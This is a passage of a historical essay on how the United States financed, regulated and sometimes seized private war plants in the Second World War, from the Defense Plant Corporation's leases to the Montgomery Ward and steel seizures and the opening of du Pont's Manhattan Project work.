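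The government paid the full cost of 22 of the 25 largest plants built during the war, and private companies contributed about 10 percent of the cost of the other three. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that the government met almost 90 percent of the cost of expansion and conversion in the aircraft industry. Steel companies, by contrast, paid for most of their industry's wartime investment. They already had a peacetime market, so a new furnace was much less risky than a bomber plant.

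Some national investment figures are a poor guide to who owned the factories. They make the public share look even larger because the official statistics count bombers and warships as investment. In an article for the Independent Institute, the economist Robert Higgs shows that private investment fell from $13.6 billion in 1940 to $7.8 billion in 1944, while government investment rose from $4.4 billion to $36.6 billion. He calculates that weapons and military bases made up about 83 percent of the apparent wartime capital formation.

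Even the DPC did not know exactly what it had spent. Its staff tried to act on every request within 24 hours. The War Department would telephone in the morning, the lawyers would have a contract ready that day, and the company would have its money the next. After the war, auditors complained of "excessive disregard of cost" and found that nobody had fully determined how much the DPC had invested in each plant. When companies returned plants, the DPC could not be sure that it had recovered all of them. Its shares of rubber and magnesium capacity are large enough that such errors matter little, but it would be unwise to rely on the recorded cost of a single plant.

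### Alcoa and Bethlehem

The leases could have been standard documents, the same for everyone, and the DPC's staff wanted them to be. Two companies got better terms.

Alcoa had started the American aluminum industry in 1888 and had produced all of the country's raw aluminum since. It was the defense agencies' only source of technical and market information about aluminum. It assured them that it had plenty of capacity, and in 1940 one member of the advisory commission predicted a glut. Officials then worked out how much aluminum Roosevelt's aircraft program would need and found that the country would be at least 600 million pounds short.

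In June 1941 the DPC's staff negotiated a lease with Reynolds Metals, a competitor of Alcoa. Before they could sign it, Jones took over and negotiated for a week with Alcoa's chairman. He began by asking how aluminum was made. Under the resulting deal, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of new capacity, and Reynolds would operate only 100 million of it. Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the net profits from the DPC's aluminum plants and pay the other 85 percent as rent, and the DPC would reimburse it for any losses. If demand fell far enough, the DPC would have to cut output in its own plants twice as deeply as Alcoa did. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, called it "about the worst contract the government has ever signed." Less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready by the attack on Pearl Harbor.

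Owning the plants was of little benefit to the government in this deal. The government's Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) would own them, but Alcoa would build them, keep part of the profit, and set the price of the ore sold to the DPC's alumina plants.

Bethlehem Steel's chief executive, Eugene Grace, said in May 1940 that plants of no commercial value did not justify "spending our stockholders' money." Du Pont had reasoned similarly in 1917, and Grace was describing his duty fairly. The DPC reached agreements with U.S. Steel, Inland and Republic, but Bethlehem held out until Jones intervened, and it got better terms than the others. Jones himself thought the deal "none too good a contract." Durr resigned in October 1941. In a memo he leaked to Congress, he wrote that the government must not admit being "weaker than any of its corporations."

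Alcoa won favorable terms because nobody else could smelt aluminum on that scale. Bethlehem had competitors, so its better terms probably owed more to its stubbornness and to Jones, who liked to bargain over each deal in person and had little faith in the defense program. After Pearl Harbor he stopped haggling over individual leases, and the DPC went back to its standard terms. The government was therefore partly responsible for its weak bargaining position in 1941, though in aluminum its position would have been weak no matter who negotiated.

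### What the owners could keep

In peacetime the Navy advertised what it wanted, opened sealed bids and gave the work to the lowest responsible bidder. *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a history of the wartime Navy Department, says this stopped working in the spring of 1940 because companies could not name a fixed price for large ships and aircraft without taking an enormous risk, and had no reason to compete when demand far exceeded supply. In June Congress let the Navy negotiate its ship and aircraft contracts instead, and it later extended this power to all wartime procurement. The Navy and the company now had to agree on a price for something the company had often never made. If they set the price much too high, the company could make a fortune through no skill of its own.

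Congress limited wartime profits in two ways. The October 1940 law that allowed the five-year write-offs also introduced an excess profits tax, an additional tax on profits above what the law treated as normal for each company. From April 1942 the government could also reopen contracts and recover profits it judged excessive, a process called renegotiation.

The law, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), required officials to put a clause in every new contract over $100,000 allowing them to revise the price once they could judge the profits with reasonable certainty. If a subcontractor's price came down, the government could claim that saving from the main contractor too. According to Boyd's *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*, the law gave this power to the secretaries of war and the navy and the chairman of the Maritime Commission.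 The departments that had agreed to a price therefore also decided whether it had been too high.

The Lincoln Electric Company of Cleveland made welding equipment, and its sales boomed as shipyards and aircraft plants expanded. In September 1943 its president and owner, James Lincoln, went to Washington to argue with Navy officials over how much of his 1942 profit he should give back. The refund came to $3.25 million, but Wilson (2010), in *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register*, points out that it cost the company only about $600,000 because taxes were so high.

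| Lincoln Electric's 1942 refund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit that the Navy recovered | $3,250,000 |
| Tax the company would otherwise have owed on that profit | about $2,650,000 |
| Net cost to the company | about $600,000 |

The government therefore taxed the last dollars of the company's profit at about 82 percent, so most of what the Navy recovered would have gone to the Treasury anyway.

On average, renegotiation cut companies' pre-tax profit margins from 18.5 percent of sales to 10.8 percent, so a company gave up $7.70 on every $100 of sales. If it was taxed at Lincoln Electric's rate, its owners would have lost about $1.40 of that, because the rest would have gone to tax anyway.

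Businessmen fought hard against renegotiation, partly for practical reasons. The Northern Pump Company of Minneapolis published a pamphlet called *Dictatorship over United States Industry*, and Lincoln took his case to court. Companies expected military orders to stop at the end of the war, as they had in 1918, and wanted reserves to carry them through. In 1941 the general manager of Beech Aircraft complained that a proposed profit cap of 7 percent of costs, perhaps 1.5 percent after tax, would leave the industry unable to survive the transition. Renegotiation was also harder to plan for than a known tax rate, because an official decided after the fact what a company should have earned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948.

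Marbury and Bowie argue in *Renegotiation and Procurement* that renegotiation was not simply a more flexible tax, and the two did work differently. A tax took part of the profit after the government had paid a high price, while a renegotiator could also lower the price itself. This mattered when taxes were so steep that companies had little reason to watch their costs. At a tax rate of 82 percent, a company that saved a dollar kept 18 cents.

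High taxes also made the five-year write-off much more valuable than it had looked in 1940. At an 82 percent tax rate, deducting the full cost of a $1 million building saved $820,000. A profitable firm that used the write-off could therefore end the war owning a plant for which the Treasury had, in effect, paid most of the cost. Durr had objected to something similar in the Curtiss-Wright loan.

Owners did well overall. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward's estimate that industrial profits rose by 350 percent before tax and 120 percent after tax, while prices rose by 20 percent and wages by 50 percent before tax. Macmillan's *Financing the War*, a textbook account, reports that after-tax profits nearly doubled between 1940 and 1945. On Milward's figures, companies kept only about half as much of each dollar of profit as before, but their after-tax profits, adjusted for prices, still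 rose by more than 80 percent.

These figures show that the state did not take the owners' income. They also do not show large-scale profiteering, because 1939 and 1940 were poor baseline years and output had since risen enormously.

### Who got the contracts

Only some firms made profits on this scale. In the last seven months of 1940, the Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts, with 60 percent going to 20 firms and 86.4 percent to 100. These figures come from the official history of the WPB, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020).

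The history blames the preference for large contractors on the pressure procurement officers faced. Investigators had sharply reminded them that they were personally responsible for making sure contractors delivered. Giving an order to General Motors was unlikely to raise questions, whereas splitting it among 30 machine shops meant that any of the 30 could fail to deliver. A wartime report excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020) blames the administrators, who came "almost exclusively from the ranks of big business." It found that 56 of the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments held more than 75 percent of Army and Navy contracts, while over 174,000 had no part in the program.

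The 184,230 must include many bakeries, furniture shops and other businesses that would not have been considered for tank production, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. The figures also count the full value of a prime contract for the company that signed it, even if subcontractors did half the work. But that company chose its subcontractors, and it was the one in a position to ask the DPC for a plant.

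In 1946 Senator James Murray of Montana presented a 359-page report on the war's effect on economic concentration. Time's *Bigger Bigger* called part of his speech demagogy but printed his figures, including that 2 percent of companies accounted for 62 percent of manufacturing employment. Without a prewar figure for comparison, this does not show what the war changed. Murray also made a less common complaint, that large companies were getting the patents on research that taxpayers had paid for. The DPC had been careful to keep title to buildings and lathes, but Murray was pointing out that contractors could still take the knowledge with them.

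### The plants after 1945

The government owned a great deal of industry in 1945 and disposed of most of it quickly. According to Higgs's figures in the Independent Institute article, the government-owned plant and equipment that private firms operated was valued at $50.2 billion in 1945 and $19.4 billion in 1949, in 1958 prices. Some of this fall was wear and tear, and some was a change in valuation, because the statisticians recorded a plant at its original cost while the government owned it and at its sale price afterward.

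Companies often bought the plants for far less than they had cost to build. In 1946 U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for the government's steelworks at Geneva, Utah, about a quarter of its construction cost. Some critics called such sales sweetheart deals. Defenders replied that the buyers had to spend heavily to convert the plants to civilian work. They had a point, since a Federal Reserve analyst reported in 1946 that most observers considered about two-thirds of the government's war plants unsuitable for peacetime production. The aircraft industry had received more than $3 billion of public investment and now had few customers. Many plants were also in the wrong place, because officials had put ordnance works more than 200 miles from the coast for fear of attack, and members of Congress had lobbied for plants in their own districts.

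The best defense of Curtiss-Wright and Bethlehem is that, if two-thirds of the plants had little use after the war, companies that refused to build them with their own money judged the risk correctly. In that case, a company's option to buy was also valuable mainly for the good plants, because it could buy those and leave the government with the rest.

Because the government owned the plants, it could choose who took them over. Alcoa had built and run most of the new aluminum plants, but the government sold or leased many of them to Reynolds and to the industrialist Henry Kaiser. This ended Alcoa's monopoly, which the wartime contract had seemed to protect. If the government had instead lent Alcoa the money on the Curtiss-Wright terms, Alcoa would have owned the plants, and the government could not have sold or leased them to other companies.

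Synthetic rubber stayed in public ownership longer than any other industry that was later privatized. Japan had captured about 97 percent of America's rubber supply by early 1942, and the DPC spent some $700 million on 51 plants to replace it. The government kept most of them after the war for national security. In the late 1940s, researchers developed a better process that made synthetic rubber good enough to compete with natural rubber. The government sold the plants in the mid-1950s, after the Korean War, for slightly more than their original cost, though prices had risen a good deal by then, so the real return was lower. Bossie and Mason take this as proof that the public sector can develop and run a competitive industry. The case is good evidence that it can develop one, but private companies operated the plants under contract, so it is much weaker evidence that officials could have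 run them.

The government never sold the war plants that made nuclear material, and it still uses the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement for ammunition, which has no civilian market.

### The dispute over *Destructive Creation*

Mark Wilson's 2016 book uses this record to argue that Americans have misremembered how the country armed itself. He spent ten years in military archives and in the papers of companies such as Boeing, Ford and du Pont. In UNC Charlotte's *Historian's work focuses on World War II and the power of mobilization* (2016), he describes two familiar accounts of the home front, one that celebrates entrepreneurs and another that accuses them of profiteering and manipulating the government. He thinks both leave out the public officials who financed and supervised the work. Bossie and Mason take their totals for federal investment and for the 25 largest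 plants from his book.

Wilson also gives evidence that many executives opposed the policy for which business later took credit. J. Howard Pew of Sun Oil argued that if war production relied on government control and operation, "then Hitlerism wins." Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, wondered whether winning the peace economically mattered as much as winning the war. Such men did not design the program of public factories, whatever their companies later did in them. Higgs agrees with Wilson on this point, even though he considers the investment largely wasteful. He quotes the sociologist Gregory Hooks, who found that War Department officials directed the expansion of industrial capacity, not business executives or dollar-a-year men.

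The best-known recent version of the account Wilson argues against is Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge: How American Business Produced Victory in World War II* (2012), whose protagonist is Knudsen. Fresh Economic Thinking's *Economic lessons from Freedom's Forge* describes the book as stories of the businessmen who "orchestrated the wartime production build-up." American Affairs disputes this view of Knudsen, arguing that he was out of his depth in finance and in the bureaucracy, and that government lawyers designed the lease that got the factories built. Knudsen's commission had, after all, drawn up the Curtiss-Wright loan.

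The case for business leadership is stronger if it rests on the organizations and plants that companies already had than if it depends on Knudsen's talents as an official. Even Durr, who distrusted corporate power, thought existing companies had to run the plants, because they had the organization and there was no time to create another. Without such a company, the owner of an empty building near Cincinnati could not have made engines in it. Much wartime production also came from plants that existed before the war. Higgs cites a WPB report that more intensive use of existing facilities contributed nearly as much to the rise in output as new construction did. Factories in the metal industries ran nearly twice as intensively in early 1943 as before the war, and about two-thirds more intensively in late 1944. Most of those older factories were private, and their owners and managers had built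 them up over decades without the DPC.

The investment accounts refute the idea that private capital rearmed the country once the government stopped obstructing it. In the summer and fall of 1940, the government offered companies first a cheap loan, then bank contracts and then tax concessions, but they mostly declined to build the largest and riskiest plants. The accounts do not refute the claim that business supplied the management, and Wilson's argument does not depend on refuting it. They also cannot settle how much credit each side deserves, since the plants and the organizations that ran them were useless without each other.

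Duncan objects that Wilson presses his argument further than his evidence allows. Wilson denies that the war created an alliance between the military and large corporations, yet he describes government agencies headed by businessmen and companies that increasingly depended on public plants. He plays down the dominance of big firms by pointing to growth in subcontracting. Duncan replies that medium-sized firms faced high costs in converting to war work and that large firms still held most of the prime contracts. Wilson shows that sudden cancellations, such as the Army's cuts to its tank program, hurt contractors. But other orders, including those for Boeing's B-29 bomber, grew at the same time and made up for some of the losses.

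The contract figures support Duncan on the large firms but do little to weaken Wilson's main point, because a company can resent the government as a customer and still grow rich from its contracts, as General Motors plainly did. Duncan has a better argument against using the war as a model. Wilson suggests that the war may offer guidance on climate change and health care. Duncan thinks this overlooks how unusual the war was in having a single aim, to produce weapons in great quantity, whereas a peacetime economy has many conflicting wants.

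## Executive orders and court cases: the seizure of American plants

Most large companies profited enough from war contracts that the government did not have to force them to work. When a strike stopped production, or an employer refused to obey a federal labor board, Roosevelt could order a plant seizure, in which the government took temporary possession of a private plant, normally without taking title. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures during labor disputes in the Second World War. Because these disputes began over wages and unions, the seizures are better evidence of who set the terms of employment than of who decided what to build.

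### Three legal bases

The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which introduced the peacetime draft, also allowed the government to place compulsory orders with manufacturers. If a manufacturer refused to fill one, the president could seize its plant. Sullivan (1945), a federal district judge in Chicago, explained in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* that the government had to place an order and the manufacturer had to refuse it before the president could seize the plant. The power therefore suited a refusal like du Pont's in 1917 better than a strike, when a company might be eager to deliver but unable to.

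Roosevelt used seizure against strikes anyway. The Army took over North American Aviation's plant in California in June 1941 and Air Associates, which made aircraft parts, in October. In the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, Fairchild and Grossman (1959) cite the 1940 act as the legal authority. Justice Felix Frankfurter took a stricter view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He counted twelve seizures by Roosevelt before June 1943. Existing law authorized three of them, and six more came after Congress had declared war. The other three took place between June and December 1941, without statutory authority or a declared war, and both aircraft seizures fall within those months. Frankfurter's reading is more convincing, because the 1940 act covered plants that refused government orders, and these two were seized over strikes.

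Congress gave the president a clearer power on June 25, 1943, in the War Labor Disputes Act, usually called the Smith-Connally Act. He could take any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce goods useful to the war, even if the government had never ordered anything from it. Before seizing one, he had to investigate and proclaim that a labor dispute had interrupted work there, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that seizure was necessary. He had to return the plant as soon as practicable, and no later than sixty days after it had recovered its earlier efficiency. The power to seize ended when President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946.

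Roosevelt's orders also cited his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief, which gave government lawyers a second argument if a court read the statute narrowly. One judge accepted this argument in full. The Ken-Rad company of Owensboro, Kentucky, made radio tubes and employed about 5,000 people. In April 1944, after the company rejected a wage order from the National War Labor Board, Army Colonel Carroll Badeau took over its plants, and the company sued him. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (Swinford, 1944), the district judge upheld the seizure under the Smith-Connally Act. He added that the commander in chief could have ordered it without any statute, as long as the president did not act arbitrarily.

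Swinford gathered from Ken-Rad's brief that the company had no serious objection to the Army using its property, provided the Army did not pay the higher wages. The company seems to have minded losing control of its payroll much more than having the Army in its plant.

### From stopped production to disobedience

Soon after Pearl Harbor, business and labor leaders agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war. In January 1942, Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board to settle labor disputes, with members representing employers, workers and the public. But the board could not enforce its decisions, which a federal appeals court described as "at most, advisory," so the government came to use plant seizure as the penalty for ignoring them.

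The purpose of seizure changed as a result. The Army had seized North American to get aircraft, but the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which made shells and woodworking machinery, was still in full production when the Army arrived in August 1942. The company had refused the board's order to accept outside arbitration and a "maintenance of membership" clause, which would have required union members to stay in the union. Its workers had not gone on strike, because the board had assured their union that it would enforce the order.

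By November 1943 the Army was in charge of leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that supplied material for pocketbooks. John Ohly of the Army's labor staff wrote in a memo that the government "doesn't care about the production of these plants as such." It wanted to show that it would not tolerate strikes and that the board's orders counted. Ohly also wrote a history of the seizures, published in 1999 as *Industrialists in olive drab*, and Fairchild and Grossman took much of their account from his manuscript.

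| Seizure | Began | Cause | Length | Who ran the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Associates | October 1941 | Strikes, after the company defied two federal labor boards | Two months | The Army, then new managers chosen by the company's directors |
| S. A. Woods | August 1942 | Company rejected a War Labor Board order; no strike | Three years | Another private company |
| Salem tanneries | November 1943 | Strike by a breakaway union | Less than two months | Existing managers, cooperating with the Army |
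| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | April 1944 | Company rejected a board order; workers struck | Less than two weeks | Commerce Department, though the chairman still gave instructions by telephone |
| Montgomery Ward, nine cities | December 1944 | Company rejected board orders; strike in Detroit | Almost ten months | The Army, which dismissed store managers |

The table overstates how often seizure was aimed at owners, because the best-documented cases are those where employers fought back. In most seizures, according to Fairchild and Grossman, the company cooperated and ran the plant as the Army's agent. An owner facing a strike he could not end could be relieved when the Army arrived.

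Together, Frankfurter's count and Waxman and Weitzman's imply that at least three-quarters of the seizures came after the Smith-Connally Act, but the totals depend on what is counted. One executive order could cover several companies, as in November 1944, when Roosevelt ordered the seizure of plants belonging to eight firms in or near Toledo, Ohio. A count of labor disputes also omits seizures for poor performance, such as the Navy's takeover of the aircraft maker Brewster Aeronautical in 1942.

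### What the Army did when it arrived

Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9473* (1944), for the International Nickel Company's plants in West Virginia, and his *Executive Order 9496* (1944), for the Toledo firms, follow the same pattern. The first paragraph of each order authorized the secretary of war to run the plants however he thought necessary, hire workers, use the companies' contractual rights and sell their products. In the third paragraph, Roosevelt told him to let the existing managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible, consistent with the aims of this order."

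The last few words of that clause are important. If a strike had caused the seizure, the order was meant to get people back to work. Managers usually wanted this too, and so could keep almost all of their authority. But if an employer had defied the War Labor Board, the government wanted to enforce the board's decision, and the clause protected his managers only while they complied with that decision.

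Officers first determined what terms of employment were in effect on the day of the seizure, because the Smith-Connally Act required them to keep those terms unless the terms violated federal law or the War Labor Board approved a change. Determining the terms was difficult because the board wrote its orders in general language and expected the two sides to work out the details.

The Army tried to stay neutral while both sides tried to use it. Managers saw a chance to punish strike leaders and tighten discipline, while unions hoped to get rid of unfriendly supervisors and settle old grievances. In some plants, officers insisted on approving any serious punishment during the first tense days. They usually left ordinary grievances to the company and intervened only if there was no provision for arbitration.

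Neither executive order has a clause on who would take the profits or bear the losses. Ken-Rad's plants ran on government money, while others ran on the company's own funds. The Army planned for officers to hand back a plant at the end of a shift if the government was paying and during a shift if the company was, presumably because this made the accounts easier to close.

A cooperative company therefore kept its title, its managers and its products, and the orders did not take its profits. But it lost the power to settle wages and union terms by itself. Many employers cared about that power, but losing it fell far short of nationalization.

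### Montgomery Ward

Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, detested unions and the New Deal. His mail-order and department store company had 78,000 employees and about 30 million customers, and it sold American farmers a fifth of the manufactured goods they bought.

In 1942 Avery rejected a contract the War Labor Board had worked out for the company's Chicago warehouse, and said he would accept it only if the president personally ordered him to. Roosevelt did, and Avery signed under protest. When the contract ran out a year later, he refused to renew it, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The board told him to extend it until the workers could vote. He refused again, and on April 12, 1944 they went on strike.

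Avery's lawyers argued that a store was not part of the war effort. Attorney General Francis Biddle pointed out that the company had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce materials by presenting itself as essential. Biddle advised Roosevelt that the Smith-Connally Act covered the company. He also argued that the president's constitutional powers were enough on their own, because they allowed him to take reasonable steps to prevent labor disturbances that could seriously interfere with the war.

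On April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago properties. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had pleaded with him not to send soldiers to sell women's underwear. Soldiers went anyway, but only to back up civilian officials. Biddle flew to Chicago himself, and on April 27 Avery refused to leave his chair. Avery called Biddle a "New Dealer," which he meant as an insult, before two soldiers carried him out of the building. A photograph of Avery, nearly 70, with his arms crossed as the two soldiers held him up, made front pages across the country.

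The picture did not help the government. In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. One Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler," and the House set up a committee to investigate. Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. The government withdrew in less than two weeks, as soon as the union won the workers' vote.

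Waxman and Weitzman attribute the quick withdrawal largely to the public reaction in an election year, while Fairchild and Grossman connect it with the vote. The two explanations are compatible, since the result of the vote gave officials a respectable reason to leave a business they were not managing very well.

Avery then refused to extend the old contract, even though the union had won the vote. In December 1944 workers struck at the company's Detroit stores, and Roosevelt feared that workers in nearby war plants would join them. Because the Commerce Department had handled the April seizure so badly, he assigned this one to the Army, over its objections. On December 28 the Army took over properties in nine cities, from Jamaica, New York, to Portland, Oregon. It impounded company records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors who would not cooperate, and took control of other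 properties the business could not run without.

The government had asked a federal court to confirm that the seizure was legal. On January 27, 1945, Sullivan ruled that it was not. The Smith-Connally Act covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining," and he found no dictionary that defined production to include retail selling. He also rejected the constitutional argument. He reasoned that a commander in chief might seize property near the fighting, or when the danger was too urgent for Congress to act, but that a store in Chicago met neither condition.

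He let the Army stay while the government appealed. The War Department held off on enforcing the union's main demands for fear of damaging its case, and the workers grew bitter about the delay. In June a divided appeals court reversed the decision. It held that production could include handling and transporting goods, so it did not have to decide whether the president could have acted without a statute.

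Sullivan's reading of the word was more convincing than the appeals court's, which suited the war economy better than it fit the sentence Congress had written. The company did make parts for military aircraft at a factory in Springfield, Illinois, but the government had seized that factory separately in May 1944, and it was not part of the case.

The Army returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before the government was due to reply to the company in the Supreme Court. In November the justices set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. Avery thus avoided a final ruling against him, but the Army had already put most of the union's demands into effect.

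### Installing new managers

Avery's managers were a nuisance to the Army, but it could replace them. Officers faced a more serious problem at Air Associates in 1941, because the Army needed the company's aircraft parts and could not quickly get them elsewhere. Air Forces officers threatened to cancel the company's contracts if it did not settle with its union. The threat had no effect, and the officers then discovered that canceling the contracts would have meant losing production.

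After the seizure, the War Department pressed the company's directors to replace the managers, and the directors reluctantly agreed. Advance payments on military contracts and easier terms from its bank helped keep the company solvent. The new president was willing to meet the union, although he was no keener than his predecessor to grant its demands. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later.

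Within three months Air Associates was behind on production again. Production improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. This is one small company, and the managers may have been lucky in their timing. Still, the episode suggests that the old managers, though very bad at dealing with a union, knew something about making aircraft parts that their replacements did not.

At S. A. Woods, the Army had no independent directors to turn to because the president and vice president owned a controlling interest. It brought in the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants as its agent. Murray accepted the union contract that Woods had refused, and production continued.

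The arrangement was then hard to end. The Army could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere, but the War Production Board wanted Woods's other plant to keep making woodworking machinery for the lumber industry, and Murray was reluctant to make the machinery without the more profitable shell contracts. So the War Department kept buying shells it did not need, partly to avoid the embarrassment of closing a plant it had seized in the name of good labor relations. It did not leave until the end of August 1945.

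Fairchild and Grossman report that the Army's labor staff regarded Woods as proof that a private company could operate a seized plant. That conclusion is fair, but the Army never used the method again. It had removed the owners from control but now depended on another company, which also set conditions.

### Truman and the steel mills

Seven years later, during the Korean War, Truman tried to use the same power on a much larger scale. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

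The steel seizure was mild compared with others. Sawyer asked the presidents of the steel companies to run the mills for the government. Managers still collected and spent money in the companies' names, and the companies could keep paying dividends unless Sawyer directed otherwise. But he could also set wages and working conditions, the subject of the dispute.

The companies sued, and on June 2 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the majority opinion, found that no statute authorized the seizure. Roosevelt's power under the Smith-Connally Act had expired, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents a new seizure power for labor disputes. Black also held that a commander in chief could not take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production, because that was a job for lawmakers.

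In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson set out a test that courts and lawyers still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does. When Congress has neither granted nor denied him authority, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

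The decision left Congress free to authorize plant seizures, as it had done at least sixteen times since 1916, always with limits on when or for how long. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, already allowed the president to take property under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met those conditions, and called the 1950 act's procedure too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Most of Roosevelt's seizures after June 1943 would pass Jackson's test easily, because they rested on a statute written for the purpose.

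Waxman and Weitzman think the case leaves open how the Court would have ruled if Congress had said nothing about seizure. The government's lawyers had copied much of their constitutional argument almost word for word from their Montgomery Ward briefs, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had advised Biddle in 1944, quoted Biddle with approval in his dissent. Biddle doubted that the Court had discredited his view, at least for a war like the Second World War, but Black's opinion gives that view little support.

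Justice William Douglas pointed out that the Constitution requires the government to pay for a plant it seizes, even if it holds the plant for only a week or a month. He concluded that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize the seizure.

An owner could claim compensation for a lawful seizure, but earlier decisions made it doubtful that he could recover anything for an unlawful one. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this doubt as a reason to decide the steel case at once instead of letting the companies sue for damages later. It also thought the harm from the government running their businesses would be hard to measure.

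Because the government compensated owners, seizure was a weak financial punishment, as it had been in the First World War. But Avery's grievance was mostly about the union, and no payment would have settled it.

### How much the threat was worth

Seizures may have been rare because the threat worked so well that the government seldom had to carry it out, or because officials were afraid to use it, and there is evidence for both explanations.

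Most employers and unions accepted the War Labor Board's decisions, although the law did not require it. Even Avery gave way in 1942 when Roosevelt ordered him to. The Woods workers kept working because they trusted the government to act against their employer, so the threat of seizure prevented at least one strike. It is hard to tell how many companies complied out of fear of seizure, because patriotism, public opinion and profitable contracts also gave them reasons to comply.

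The War Department had tried to avoid taking over the Salem tanneries, some textile mills in Fall River, and Montgomery Ward. Each seizure took up officers' time and used up goodwill, and a company that resisted could keep the Army in disputes about bulletin boards and back pay for months or years. Avery, Montgomery Ward's chairman, lost his office twice and never seems to have changed his mind.

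Fairchild and Grossman call seizure an unqualified success at keeping up production, and effective at enforcing labor policy while it lasted. Their claim about production is sound for strikes, because workers generally returned when the Army arrived and the managers were still there to direct them. The record is much weaker evidence that seizure would work against owners who resisted, because in most cases the owners sided with the Army.

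A few seizures can frighten many owners if the consequences are severe enough. The historian Peter Hayes argues in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* that the Nazi state's rare expropriations intimidated other German firms, even though the regime preferred to offer incentives. An American owner had less to fear because he could sue the officer who took his plant, claim payment, and expect to get the plant back.

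The seizures show that the American government could impose a union contract on an employer who refused one, though doing so caused it some political damage. They are poor evidence that it could have made a company do difficult technical work against its will. Woods made shells, which the Army could buy elsewhere, and Montgomery Ward was a retailer. Air Associates came closest to a real test, and its production recovered only after the old managers came back. The government never tried to seize a company like du Pont and make its engineers design something new.

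## Contracts: private companies in the Manhattan Project

In the fall of 1942, the government needed du Pont's engineers to design a new kind of factory, one that could make about a pound of plutonium a day. Even a year later, scientists had made only about four-millionths of a pound in all. The Army asked du Pont to take the job, heard the company's objections and asked again, but did not seize anything. Du Pont then signed a contract that gave it no profit and almost no financial risk.

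### The Army, the universities and the companies

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to split others. The two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest because its atoms have nearly the same mass as the others. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which engineers then called a pile. The government pursued both because nobody knew which would work.

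The Army commanded the project and paid for it. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 of the Manhattan District, as the Army called it. Universities had begun the scientific work under contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a government agency headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and they continued to do much of it. Private companies designed and built the plants and ran most of them.

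| Plant | Main research | Design and construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington: three piles and plants to recover the plutonium | University of Chicago | Du Pont | Du Pont; General Electric from September 1946 |
| X-10, Oak Ridge, Tennessee: trial plutonium plant | University of Chicago | Du Pont | University of Chicago |
| K-25, Oak Ridge: uranium separation by gaseous diffusion | Columbia University | Kellex designed it; J. A. Jones Construction built most of it | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide |
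| Y-12, Oak Ridge: uranium separation with magnets | University of California | Stone and Webster | Tennessee Eastman |

The Manhattan District (1946) recorded its dealings with these contractors in its own history. According to OSTI's *Manhattan District History*, Groves commissioned the work in late 1944, and a longtime civilian employee of the Army Corps of Engineers edited it. It is the Army's account of itself, but its writers had access to the files and admitted some awkward episodes.

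A single plant could involve many companies. In December 1942 the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg signed a secret letter contract for K-25 and created a wholly owned subsidiary, Kellex, for security and accounting reasons. According to the Manhattan District, Kellex had overall responsibility for planning and design, and 96 contractors supplied the major equipment. The plant had cost more than $500 million by mid-1946. James Chapman, a Stone and Webster engineer at Y-12, remembered above all the pressure to work quickly (*James Chapman's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

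The division of labor between universities and companies was not always clear. The University of Chicago ran the trial pile that du Pont had built at Oak Ridge. In February 1945 Carbide took over Columbia's diffusion laboratories, and so managed research that the university had begun.

### Why du Pont hesitated

The Army brought du Pont in gradually and at first told it very little. In August and September 1942, the company lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago for work that officials described only as having great military importance. On October 3, it agreed to help design a trial plant for recovering plutonium, still without knowing the purpose. Officials explained the purpose in November, and du Pont sent a team to Chicago for three days.

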